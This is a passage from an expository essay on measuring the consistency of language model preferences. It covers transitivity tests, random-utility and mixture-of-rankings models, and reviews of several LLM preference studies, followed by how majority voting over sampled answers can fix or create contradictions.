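| Snack choices | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| First adviser | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Second adviser | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

A researcher who says that a set of choices "violates random utility" could therefore mean that it violates the model with fixed utilities and independent noise, or that it violates the general model. The first adviser's choices rule out fixed utilities with independent noise but fit the general model exactly. The two advisers' choices also show that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the triangle inequality implies the other. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* makes the same point about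 the two conditions and defines the mixture of rankings for language models as well as for people and animals.

### Separate calls to a language model

Now suppose that a language model compares the three bridge designs in the way the adviser chooses meeting places. In each conversation it follows one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each with probability one third. An evaluator makes three separate calls, one for each pair. The model draws a new ranking for each call, so it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 2/3 each, independently. The probability of a cycle in one direction or the other is

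$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{8}{27} + \tfrac{1}{27} = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

One trial in three gives a cyclic triple, although every ranking the model uses is consistent. If the model tossed a coin for every pair, only one trial in four would give a cyclic triple.

One third is also the most that any mixture of consistent rankings can produce in separate calls. Let *s* be the sum of the probabilities of the three choices in a cycle, which the triangle inequalities keep between 1 and 2. For a given *s*, cycles are most common when the three probabilities are equal, and their total probability is then

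$$1 - s + \frac{s^2}{3}.$$

This equals 1/3 when *s* is 1 or 2 and is smaller in between. If an evaluator finds cycles in half of a large number of trials, no mixture of consistent rankings can explain that rate. If the rate is 30%, the model's rankings might all be consistent.

Birnbaum's remedy of looking at patterns does not work for separate calls. A person's three choices in one block may share a state of mind, but three separate calls share only the model and its prompt, and the evaluator could group them into trials in any order. The choice proportions therefore determine how often each pattern appears. If two models behaved like Birnbaum's two people but drew a new state for each call, the one with only consistent rankings would show cycles in 33.3% of trials, and the one with only cyclic preferences would show them in 32.7%. The gap comes from the slight difference in their choice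 proportions.

The independence assumption, much disputed for people, is therefore reasonable for separate calls to a language model, provided that the model has no memory of earlier conversations and the developer does not change it between calls. This makes the statistical test of the triangle inequality more trustworthy for a language model than for a student. But it also means that an evaluator who can only make separate calls can never tell whether a model that passes the test has consistent rankings.

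Asking for all three comparisons in one conversation tests whether the model can keep its answers consistent when it can see them. If the model in the bridge example keeps to one ranking throughout each conversation, its cycles disappear, even though it still chooses A over B in two thirds of conversations. The evaluator cannot tell from this how the model would compare A and C if asked only about them, because it can work out the last answer from the earlier ones, as it can with probabilities stated in one conversation.

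An evaluator could treat each conversation as one of Birnbaum's blocks, repeat it many times and count the patterns. But the error rate would be hard to estimate, because the model could copy its first answer when the same question came up again in a conversation. If it always did, it would never reverse itself, and the evaluator would estimate an error rate of zero even if many first answers were slips. Any cycle those slips caused would then look like a true preference.

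## What transitivity tests show in language models

Some researchers have concluded that large language models have coherent preferences, and others that the models' choices often fit no ranking. The researchers asked the models about different things. Some tested averages over many prompts, while others tested the probabilities of a model's answers to a single prompt.

### One noisy utility for each outcome

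Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times in each, and pooled the answers into one choice probability for the pair.

They then fitted a model in which each outcome has a utility that varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

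$$P(xy) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Mazeika and colleagues treat a good fit as evidence that a model's preferences are coherent. To measure the fit, they checked how often the utilities predicted which option the model chose more often in pairs left out of the fitting. Accuracy rose with model size. The chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that tosses a coin. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. From the fitted utilities they calculate, for example, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

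The results show that the larger models' pooled choices mostly follow one ranking, but they provide less evidence about close decisions. Three outcomes picked from a varied list will often differ greatly in appeal. A model that chose the better outcome 97% of the time in two comparisons and 99.5% of the time in the third would produce a cycle in only about 0.6% of trials. The accuracy measure also treats a 51% preference the same as a 100% preference, so it does not test whether the formula predicts the right probabilities. Even if one noisy utility per outcome fits the choices well, several rankings might fit them better.

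There is some evidence that the utilities also predict answers outside forced choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Because σ can differ between outcomes, the formula allows choice patterns that fixed utilities with equal noise do not. Suppose three bridge designs, A, B and C, have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The model would then choose A over B 92% of the time and B over C 63% of the time, but A over C only 74% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, because 74% is less than 92%. The choices still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and a mixture of orderings can produce them.

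### Gambles put to ten Llama models

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 the kind of gambles that Tversky had given students. Half were base models, and half had been trained further for chat or instructions. The researchers used five sets of five gambles and six prompt formats, with the chance of winning written as "7/24" or "29.17%", for example. The models answered with a single token, and no choice could influence another.

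There were 60,000 choices in all. Song and colleagues kept the six formats separate but pooled the two orders, so the proportion for each pair came from 20 choices. They then tested whether weak stochastic transitivity or a mixture of orderings explained the proportions better than an unrestricted model, which allows any choice probabilities. They measured this with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under the transitive model than under the unrestricted one. They counted a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence of intransitive choices.

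Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors fell below that threshold, ten for the mixture and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruction-tuned models, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs, although the gambles were the same in every format. In most cases the mixture had the highest Bayes factor of the models compared.

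However, a language model can get a high Bayes factor for the mixture without having preferences. If it always chooses the gamble listed first, then after the two orders are pooled, it will have chosen each gamble in exactly half of the 20 trials for every pair. A mixture of orderings can easily produce proportions of 50%, but only about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities for five gambles fit any mixture. If every set was equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor in favor of the mixture would be about 19. For weak stochastic transitivity it would be 1, which is no evidence either way, because small departures from 50% could go in any direction. Song and colleagues found that the mixture was consistently the best account of the base models' choices, but weak preferences or a tendency to choose by position could produce the same result.

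### Testing for a single ranking in sampled answers

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking with random noise could explain the answers of seven open-weight models. In four tasks with 50 items each, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders under four versions of the prompt, with random letters as labels.

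If each item has a fixed utility and the noise is independent and equally spread, choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by how often they won and looked at every three items *i*, *j* and *k* in that order. They measured how far the probability of choosing *i* over *k* fell short of the larger of the other two probabilities, and averaged the shortfalls:

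$$D = \text{average of } \max\big(\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\;0\big).$$

Random answers produce some shortfall even when a single ranking is correct. To find out how much, the researchers simulated 1,000 sets of answers in which the chance of winning depended only on the difference between the two items' average win rates. In nearly every case, the real shortfall was larger than in the simulations. It was still larger when they analyzed each prompt and order separately, so pooling different prompts was not the cause.

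GPT-OSS-20B produced one of the clearest violations of transitivity. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

With prompt and order fixed, the typical excess shortfall was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With enough data, a test can reject a single ranking even when that ranking describes the choices almost perfectly. Such a rejection also doesn't refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because unequal noise can cause violations of strong stochastic transitivity, as in the bridge design example.

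Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own noise level and its own probability of choosing by coin toss. They left out all the comparisons of some pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single noisy ranking. The gains were largest for half-lives and car dilemmas and small or absent for jokes and populations.

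Some of the rankings seem to reflect different values. When Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to people's answers to the car dilemmas, one ranking, which spared children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of choices. Another, which favored high-status people such as doctors and executives, accounted for 26%. Gemma 4 31B's answers fit a single ranking, similar to the more common human one.

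On factual questions, several rankings suggest confusion instead. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, with a combined weight of 41%, placed Denver third among the 50 cities, while the ranking with the most weight placed it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. Because the question is factual, pluralism is not a reason to preserve both placements.

Rejecting a single ranking does not show that there are several. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the test found too many violations for a single ranking, but the fitted mixture still put essentially all its weight on one. Something other than a mixture, such as noise correlated between comparisons, must explain those violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish such noise from multiple rankings. The highest counts of rankings are also uncertain. The method found 4.9 rankings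 in DeepSeek's answers to the car dilemmas, out of a maximum of five, but in simulations it was less accurate with five rankings than with fewer.

### Moral choices read from token probabilities

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) read choice probabilities directly from the first token. They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning off. Each prompt described two wrongs and asked which was worse. The wrongs violated seven values: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity.

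Seven values make 21 pairs. The researchers used six blocks of examples, from the most to the least severe, and presented each pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities for each model, or 60 sets in all. They tested every set for weak stochastic transitivity, for a stricter condition in which the model follows one ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair, and for whether a mixture of rankings could produce it. With seven options, probabilities can satisfy the triangle inequalities without coming from such a mixture, so the researchers used a computer to search for a mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings that reproduced all 21 probabilities.

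| Model | Sets that fit one ranking | Sets that follow it at 90% or more | Sets that fit a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **36 of 60** | **8** | **13** |

The choices formed a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, far more than chance would produce. If a model settled each of the 21 comparisons in a set by tossing a coin, its choices would form a ranking in about one set in 416. Wasson and colleagues nevertheless emphasize how weak and unstable these rankings are.

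A ranking can still come from something other than moral values. Suppose the prompts always list the values in the same order, with authority before fairness, fairness before loyalty, and so on. A model that always answers "1" will then produce a perfectly transitive ranking, and reversing the order of the options will reverse the ranking.

Something close to this happened with Grok in the most severe block. In one order, it ranked a man preventing his wife from leaving home as the worst of the seven wrongs, and an American ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans as the least bad. In the other order, the two swapped places. The second set of answers passed all three tests, and was the only one of Grok's 12 sets to follow a ranking at 90% or more. Across all the models, reversing the order changed the ranking, or the particular violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases.

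Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of values. These averages satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture test for every model except Llama 4. Gemini's averages passed the mixture test even though none of its 12 individual sets had. All four models ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad, as most people had in an earlier study.

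The researchers call this an aggregation artifact. According to the paper's detailed results, GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is identical to the one it gave in the fourth block, in both orders, although the researchers write that none of the four pooled rankings matched a ranking from an individual block. Their statement is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The models may have agreed with each other because they responded to how bad each example was instead of ranking the values behind them. People had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than the examples of disloyalty in every block.

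### Why the two studies seem to disagree about mixtures

Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often predict choices well, while Wasson and colleagues found that mixtures usually fail. The two studies had no models in common and applied different tests to mixtures.

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Seven open-weight models, some of which reason before answering | Five widely used models with reasoning off |
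| **Items** | 50 jokes, people, cities or isotopes | Seven moral values, with new examples in each block |
| **Readout** | Sampled answers | First-token probabilities |
| **Data used for the mixture** | Answers pooled over four prompts and both orders | One block in one order, and later everything pooled |
| **What the mixture had to do** | Predict new pairs better than one noisy ranking | Reproduce all 21 probabilities |

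The last row matters most. A single ranking with independent noise is a mixture of orderings in the broad sense, because the noise sometimes puts a lower option above a higher one. Combining several such rankings, with some coin tosses, gives another mixture. Every model Chawla and colleagues fitted therefore belongs to the family that Wasson and colleagues tested. Five rankings can predict choices better than one even if no mixture reproduces the choices exactly.

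A model with a very clear ranking can also fail an exact test. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.999 each, and A over C with probability 0.95. It follows the ranking A, B, C at least 95% of the time in every comparison. But 0.999 + 0.999 − 0.95 is 1.048, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 1, so no mixture can produce its choices. Similarly, one of GPT-5.2's sets in the third block followed a ranking at least 90% of the time but failed the mixture test.

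An evaluator who could only sample answers would probably miss this violation. In 20 answers to each question, such a model would typically choose A over B and B over C every time and choose C over A once. A single reversal would not be significant evidence against a mixture. Token probabilities have no sampling error, so a test of them can detect violations too small to matter in practice. Wasson and colleagues could make their results easier to interpret by reporting how far each set was from the nearest mixture, as Andrews and Sarkar did for incoherent forecasts.

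The two studies agree better when both use pooled data. After pooling, four of the five models Wasson and colleagues tested fitted a mixture of rankings, and Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures only to pooled answers. Some of the rankings in a mixture may therefore come from different prompts. For example, a model might rank jokes one way when told that it is a professional comedian and another way when not told this. Chawla and colleagues checked that violations of strong stochastic transitivity persisted within each prompt and order, but they did not fit the mixture separately in each.

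To settle the question, researchers could give the same models the same items, collect both token probabilities and sampled answers, and keep the results for each prompt and order separate. Within each condition, they would then fit one ranking and several rankings and compare how well each predicts choices between new pairs. If several rankings still predicted better, differences between prompts could not explain why. They would also measure how far the choice probabilities are from the nearest mixture of rankings, using groups of five items, for which the triangle inequalities are a complete test. The larger this distance, the less well even the best mixture would describe the choices. For models that reason, they would need to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers.

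Even a perfect fit would not prove that the model follows a consistent ranking in each conversation, because changing cyclic preferences could produce the same answers across separate calls. Chawla and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

### Token probabilities as economic choices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also used token probabilities but got much better results for transitivity. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. They read the scores of the answer tokens directly for the seven open-weight models and estimated choice probabilities mostly from repeated answers for the five proprietary models.

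They point out that drawing a token by softmax is mathematically the same as choosing by fixed utilities with independent noise ε:

$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\varepsilon_i.$$

If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a softmax with scores *u* and temperature τ. Economists normally have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but a researcher with access to a language model's scores can read the utilities directly.

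This equivalence holds for any model that draws tokens by softmax, whatever text it is completing, so it does not show that the model has preferences. Because the scores within one prompt automatically form a ranking, Buchanan and Foster test whether the scores for the same portfolios stay consistent across prompts.

They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the difference in scores to remove any preference for a position. They then counted how often the model preferred A to C in groups of three portfolios where it preferred A to B and B to C. They also tested whether adding a third, worse option to two identical portfolios changed the odds of the model choosing one of the identical portfolios over the other. A perfect score on every measure is 1.

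| Model | Transitivity | Equal treatment of identical options | Stable odds after adding a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

Every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models have fairly stable rankings but that the strength of their preferences depends on how the researcher presents the options. A score of 0.122 in the last column means that the odds of choosing one portfolio over another changed 15-fold, even though the portfolios stayed the same.

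The last two columns partly measure how decisive a model is. Llama 3.1 8B does well on both, but its scores respond about 40 times less to differences in utility than Gemma's do, so its choices are closer to even whatever the researcher changes. Raising the temperature has a similar effect. A comparison that scores 0.122 at temperature 1 would score 0.41 at temperature 2. Decisiveness does not affect transitivity, which depends only on which option has the higher score.

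Every model was averse to risk, but to different degrees. Suppose one portfolio offers a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, and another offers 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. According to the utilities that Buchanan and Foster estimated, Qwen 3 8B would prefer the 12% portfolio and Ministral 3 8B the 5% one. This difference matters to someone who lets a model invest for them, but a transitivity test would not detect it, because both preferences are consistent.

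Portfolios are easier to rank than moral wrongs because two numbers completely describe each portfolio. The better results may therefore come from the subject matter as well as from correcting for position.

### Whether pooling invents a ranking

Chawla and colleagues object that pooling can make a model's preferences look stable when users get meaningfully different answers. Suppose a model recommends bridge design A over B 95% of the time when A comes first, and 25% of the time when B comes first. The average across the two orders is 60%. If a council website shuffles the designs for each visitor, about 60% of visitors will be recommended A. If the website always lists A first, about 95% will, so the average won't match what its visitors see.

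Pooling makes the mixture test easier to pass. Averaging sets of choices that each fit a mixture always gives a set that also fits, and averaging sets that do not fit can give one that does. Even a model that chose entirely by position would pass after pooling. Gemini's pooled result is therefore weak evidence that it draws on several consistent rankings.

But pooling can also make a model look less rational. Wasson and colleagues note that averaging two sets that each follow a ranking can produce a cycle, as happens when voters' rankings are combined. Llama 4's averages violated weak stochastic transitivity in 11 of the 35 groups of three values, while none of its 12 individual sets had more than five violations.

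The argument for averaging over the order of the options is that order has nothing to do with which option is better. If an evaluator wants to know how a model ranks the bridge designs, a preference for whatever comes first is an error to remove, just as a psychologist would remove it from a survey. The same argument applies to wordings that mean the same thing. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were highly correlated across seven languages and several phrasings of the question, so for those models the overall ranking does not seem to depend on one wording. Even when the correlation over many outcomes is high, outcomes that are close in utility can still change order.

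This argument does not justify averaging over the severity blocks, because they contain different questions. A model can reasonably judge physical cruelty worse than disloyalty in one pair of examples and the reverse in another. Wasson and colleagues pooled both orders and blocks, so their result does not show which kind of averaging produced the ranking. They report no test that averages the two orders within each block, which would leave 30 sets, but other researchers can run it on the probabilities they published. If most of the 30 sets fitted a ranking, position effects would explain much of the inconsistency. If few did, the orderly pooled results would come mainly from combining different questions.

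Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model may choose by position because it is indifferent. When a choice was close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that label. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, and it made the fitted utilities more accurate across a wide range of models. The identical portfolios support this interpretation. GPT-4o had no reason to prefer either one, but on average it gave one of the two labels more than 99% of the probability.

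The improved accuracy is weaker evidence, because removing a position effect would make choices easier to predict whether or not indifference caused the effect. In Grok's case, indifference would mean that it rated a man confining his wife and an ambassador telling a joke as about equally wrong. An evaluator could test this by making one of the wrongs slightly less serious, such as by adding that the ambassador apologized. If Grok was indifferent before, it should now choose the man's behavior as worse in both orders. If it still chooses by position, it is failing to compare the two wrongs, which the 50% average doesn't show.

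## Judging a vote or an average instead of a single answer

When a model's answers vary, an examiner can combine many of them into one judgement and test that instead. Developers also combine answers, because a vote is often more accurate than a single run. In the first bridge example, a vote over 101 answers removed nearly all the contradictions. But a vote can't correct a mistake that appears in most runs, and the majority answers to different questions can contradict each other even when every run is consistent.

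### Voting over chains of reasoning

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the best-known method. They sample many chains of reasoning for the same question, ignore the reasoning, and keep the final answer that occurs most often. If *a*ᵢ is the answer from run *i* of *m*, the vote picks

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a),$$

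where the symbol **1** counts 1 for each run that gave answer *a* and 0 for every other run. They call the method self-consistency, although it relies on agreement between runs and does not test whether a model's judgements fit together.

A vote estimates which answer has the highest probability across all the chains the model might write, without anyone having to calculate that probability.

Voting over 40 chains per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school math problems from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains with higher model-assigned probabilities, adjusted for length. PaLM's score barely changed, at 74.1%, because it gave all its chains nearly equal probabilities.

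Voting may work because correct chains of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken chains reach different ones. Suppose a model is right in 40% of runs and gives each of six wrong answers in 10%. The right answer will win almost every vote of 101 runs. If the wrong runs all give the same answer instead, the right answer will win only 2% of such votes. The runs are independent, but they are drawn from the same distribution, so the most likely answer usually wins even when it is wrong. Adding more runs then makes the wrong result more likely.

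### Errors that reasoning models share

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often a model's wrong answers coincide. If *n* runs on a problem are wrong, and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, the collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a (n_a - 1)}{n (n - 1)}.$$

The index is the chance that two wrong runs picked at random give the same answer. If six runs are wrong, and three of them answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20, the index is (6 + 2 + 0)/30, or about 0.27. If all six answer 12, the index is 1.

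Users of the open model Qwen3 can turn its reasoning on or off, so Althoubi could compare the same weights with and without it. The comparison covered two sizes of the model and five sets of questions, with eight runs per question. Wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on in all ten cases, typically by 0.13. The results for two of the sets were:

| Questions | Model size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
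|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 8 billion parameters | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| Competition math | 32 billion parameters | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| Graduate science, four options | 8 billion parameters | 0.650 | 0.771 |
| Graduate science, four options | 32 billion parameters | 0.609 | 0.744 |

Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. This tested whether reasoning only seems to have this effect because it solves the easier problems and leaves those with one tempting mistake. Nine of the ten cases showed the same effect at about the same size, and the other had too few such problems.

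On the competition math problems, eight votes removed a quarter of the errors in both reasoning models and the others. Accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to remove. Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning makes errors more alike, which might make voting less helpful, but also rarer. In Qwen3, the share of problems on which fewer than half the runs were right fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning.

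Agreement between runs is still useful evidence that an answer is right. When the smaller Qwen3's answers to competition math questions were ranked by agreement, a right answer placed above a wrong one 92% of the time with reasoning on and 95% with it off. But on hard questions, a model can often be wrong even when most of its runs agree. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate science questions where more than 80% of its runs agreed. The students who collected the data didn't record the exact model version, so the figure is approximate. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of majority answers fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the agreement came from the position of an option.

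Giving more weight to confident runs did not solve the problem. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. One difficulty is that the meaning of a confidence signal can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. In a formula that combined six signals, a high token probability for the answer counted in its favor when the smaller Qwen3 answered without reasoning, but against it when the model reasoned first. A chain of reasoning may commit the model to an answer, right or wrong, before the model writes it.

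### Right once, right usually or right every time

Accuracy on a single attempt does not show whether a model makes the same mistakes every time. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of being right on every question, and another is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Only repeated attempts can tell them apart:

| Score | Errors vary between attempts | Errors repeat on the same questions |
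|---|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Right at least once in five attempts | 99.999% | 90% |
| Right by majority vote of five | 99.1% | 90% |
| Right on all five attempts | 59.0% | 90% |

Voting corrects nearly all of the first model's errors and none of the second's. An examiner would prefer the first model if they judged only the voted answers, and the second if they required every attempt to be right.

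*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of scoring to questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and they scored 100% when one success in four was enough. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated attempts and the versions in a family, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Across all 18 models, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

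To find questions that expose failures, the researchers built a family from a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The results therefore don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. They do show that the best models could answer nearly all of these questions, but not reliably. A vote would correct a failure that happens in one attempt out of four. It would not help with a version of a question that the model gets wrong every time, even if the model can answer the other three versions.

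### Consistent answers that produce a contradictory vote

Voting on several related questions can create incoherence. Suppose a model answers three questions in each conversation: whether the council has the money for the bridge, whether it has planning permission, and whether it has both.

| | Money? | Permission? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second run | Yes | No | No |
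| Third run | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each run is consistent, but the majority answers are that the council has the money, has permission, and does not have both. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in 1986. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) gives a version in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. A majority finds that there was a valid contract, and a majority finds that the defendant broke it, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

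More runs can make the contradiction more likely. Suppose the model gives each of the three sets of answers with probability 1/3. It says "Yes" to money with probability 2/3, to permission with probability 2/3, and to both with probability 1/3. Three runs produce a contradictory majority 22% of the time, because that requires one run of each kind. Eleven runs produce one 63% of the time, and 101 runs more than 99% of the time. As the number of runs grows, the majority answers are increasingly likely to be "Yes" to money, "Yes" to permission and "No" to both, because each of these has a probability above a half, and together they are contradictory.

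The probabilities are coherent. If there is a 1/3 chance that the council has both, a 1/3 chance that it has only the money and a 1/3 chance that it has only permission, the chances for the three questions are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The contradiction appears when the vote rounds these numbers to "Yes", "Yes" and "No". The same thing happened in the three-way election, where a model's best answers about each candidate implied that none of them would win.

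Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, worked out when more votes help. Suppose the voters are independent, all draw their answers from the same distribution, and give every possible combination of answers some of the time. As their number grows, the chance of a contradiction then either shrinks toward zero or stays above some fixed level. In one of their examples, applied to the bridge, a model answers in 4% of runs that the council has neither the money nor permission, and gives each of the other three combinations in 32%, so the contradiction persists with more runs. In another, the model answers "Yes" to both in 64% of runs and gives each other combination in 12%. The contradiction then becomes exponentially rarer with more runs, because all three majorities are "Yes".

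Grandi proves that a majority vote among an odd number of consistent voters is always consistent if every rule connecting the answers can be split into rules about at most two of them. "If the council finishes the bridge, it must have approved it" is such a rule. For the majority vote to violate it, most runs would have to answer that the council will finish the bridge, and most would have to answer that it won't approve it. Two majorities of the same runs must overlap, so at least one run would have violated the rule itself. Three majorities need not have any run in common, so a majority vote can violate a rule linking three answers even when every run follows it. Transitivity links three preferences, which is why consistent rankings can produce a cyclic majority.

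### List and Pettit's theorem and the ways out

A different voting rule can avoid the problem only by giving up something majority voting was meant to provide. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule meeting three conditions always produces a complete and consistent set of judgements when the claims include two independent ones, their conjunction, and the negations of all three. The conditions are that the rule works for every combination of consistent answers, gives all voters an equal say, and decides each claim from the votes on that claim alone, in the same way for every claim.

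Anyone who combines a model's answers to such questions therefore has to give something up:

| Way out | Result for the three bridge runs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on money and permission, then deduce the third answer | Yes, Yes, Yes | Counting the votes on "both" |
| Vote only on "both" | No, with no answer on money or permission | A judgement on every question |
| Accept an answer only if more than two thirds of runs give it | No judgement on any question | A judgement on every question |
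| Use the most common complete set of answers | A three-way tie | Deciding each question separately |
| Keep all the answers from the first run | Yes, Yes, Yes | An equal say for every run |
| Report the proportions as probabilities | 67%, 67%, 33% | Yes-or-no answers |

The two-thirds rule works because a consistent run can include at most two of these three answers: the council has the money, it has permission, and it does not have both. The shares of runs giving each answer therefore add up to at most 200%, so they can't all exceed two thirds.

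Deducing the third answer from the votes on the first two can be more or less accurate than voting on it directly. Suppose the council has both the money and permission, and each run has an independent 65% chance of judging each one correctly. The votes on money and permission will be right, so deducing the answer gives the correct "Yes". A direct vote gives the wrong answer, because only 42% of runs will say "Yes" to both (0.65 × 0.65). Now suppose the council has the money but not permission, and 55% of runs mistakenly say it has permission. Deducing the answer gives an incorrect "Yes". A direct vote gives the correct "No", because only about 36% of runs say "Yes" to both.

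### Medians of coherent forecasts

Replacing votes with probabilities does not always avoid the problem. The mean of coherent forecasts is coherent, but their median may not be, and forecasters often use medians because one extreme answer has little effect on them. Suppose three runs give these probabilities for what the council will do:

| | Approve | Reject | Postpone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
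| First run | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Second run | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Third run | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **Mean** | **0.33** | **0.33** | **0.33** | **1.0** |
| **Median** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **0.3** |

At the median prices, a bookmaker could make a Dutch book with a guaranteed profit of 70 cents. Every run was coherent, so the profit comes entirely from using medians. Adding runs does not help if the model gives the three forecasts equally often, because each outcome then has a probability of 0.1 in about two thirds of the runs, and its median stays at 0.1.

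If each run's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to 1, the medians do too, because the run with the middle probability for approval also has the middle probability for no approval. Dividing each of the three medians in the table by their total restores coherence, but someone has to choose to add that step.

### Averaging over the order of the evidence

An examiner can also average over runs that receive the same evidence in different orders. Suppose a model sees ten tosses of a coin, seven of which land heads, and must give the probability that the next toss will be heads. If the tosses are independent, their order carries no information, so it should not affect the forecast. Statisticians call such data exchangeable.

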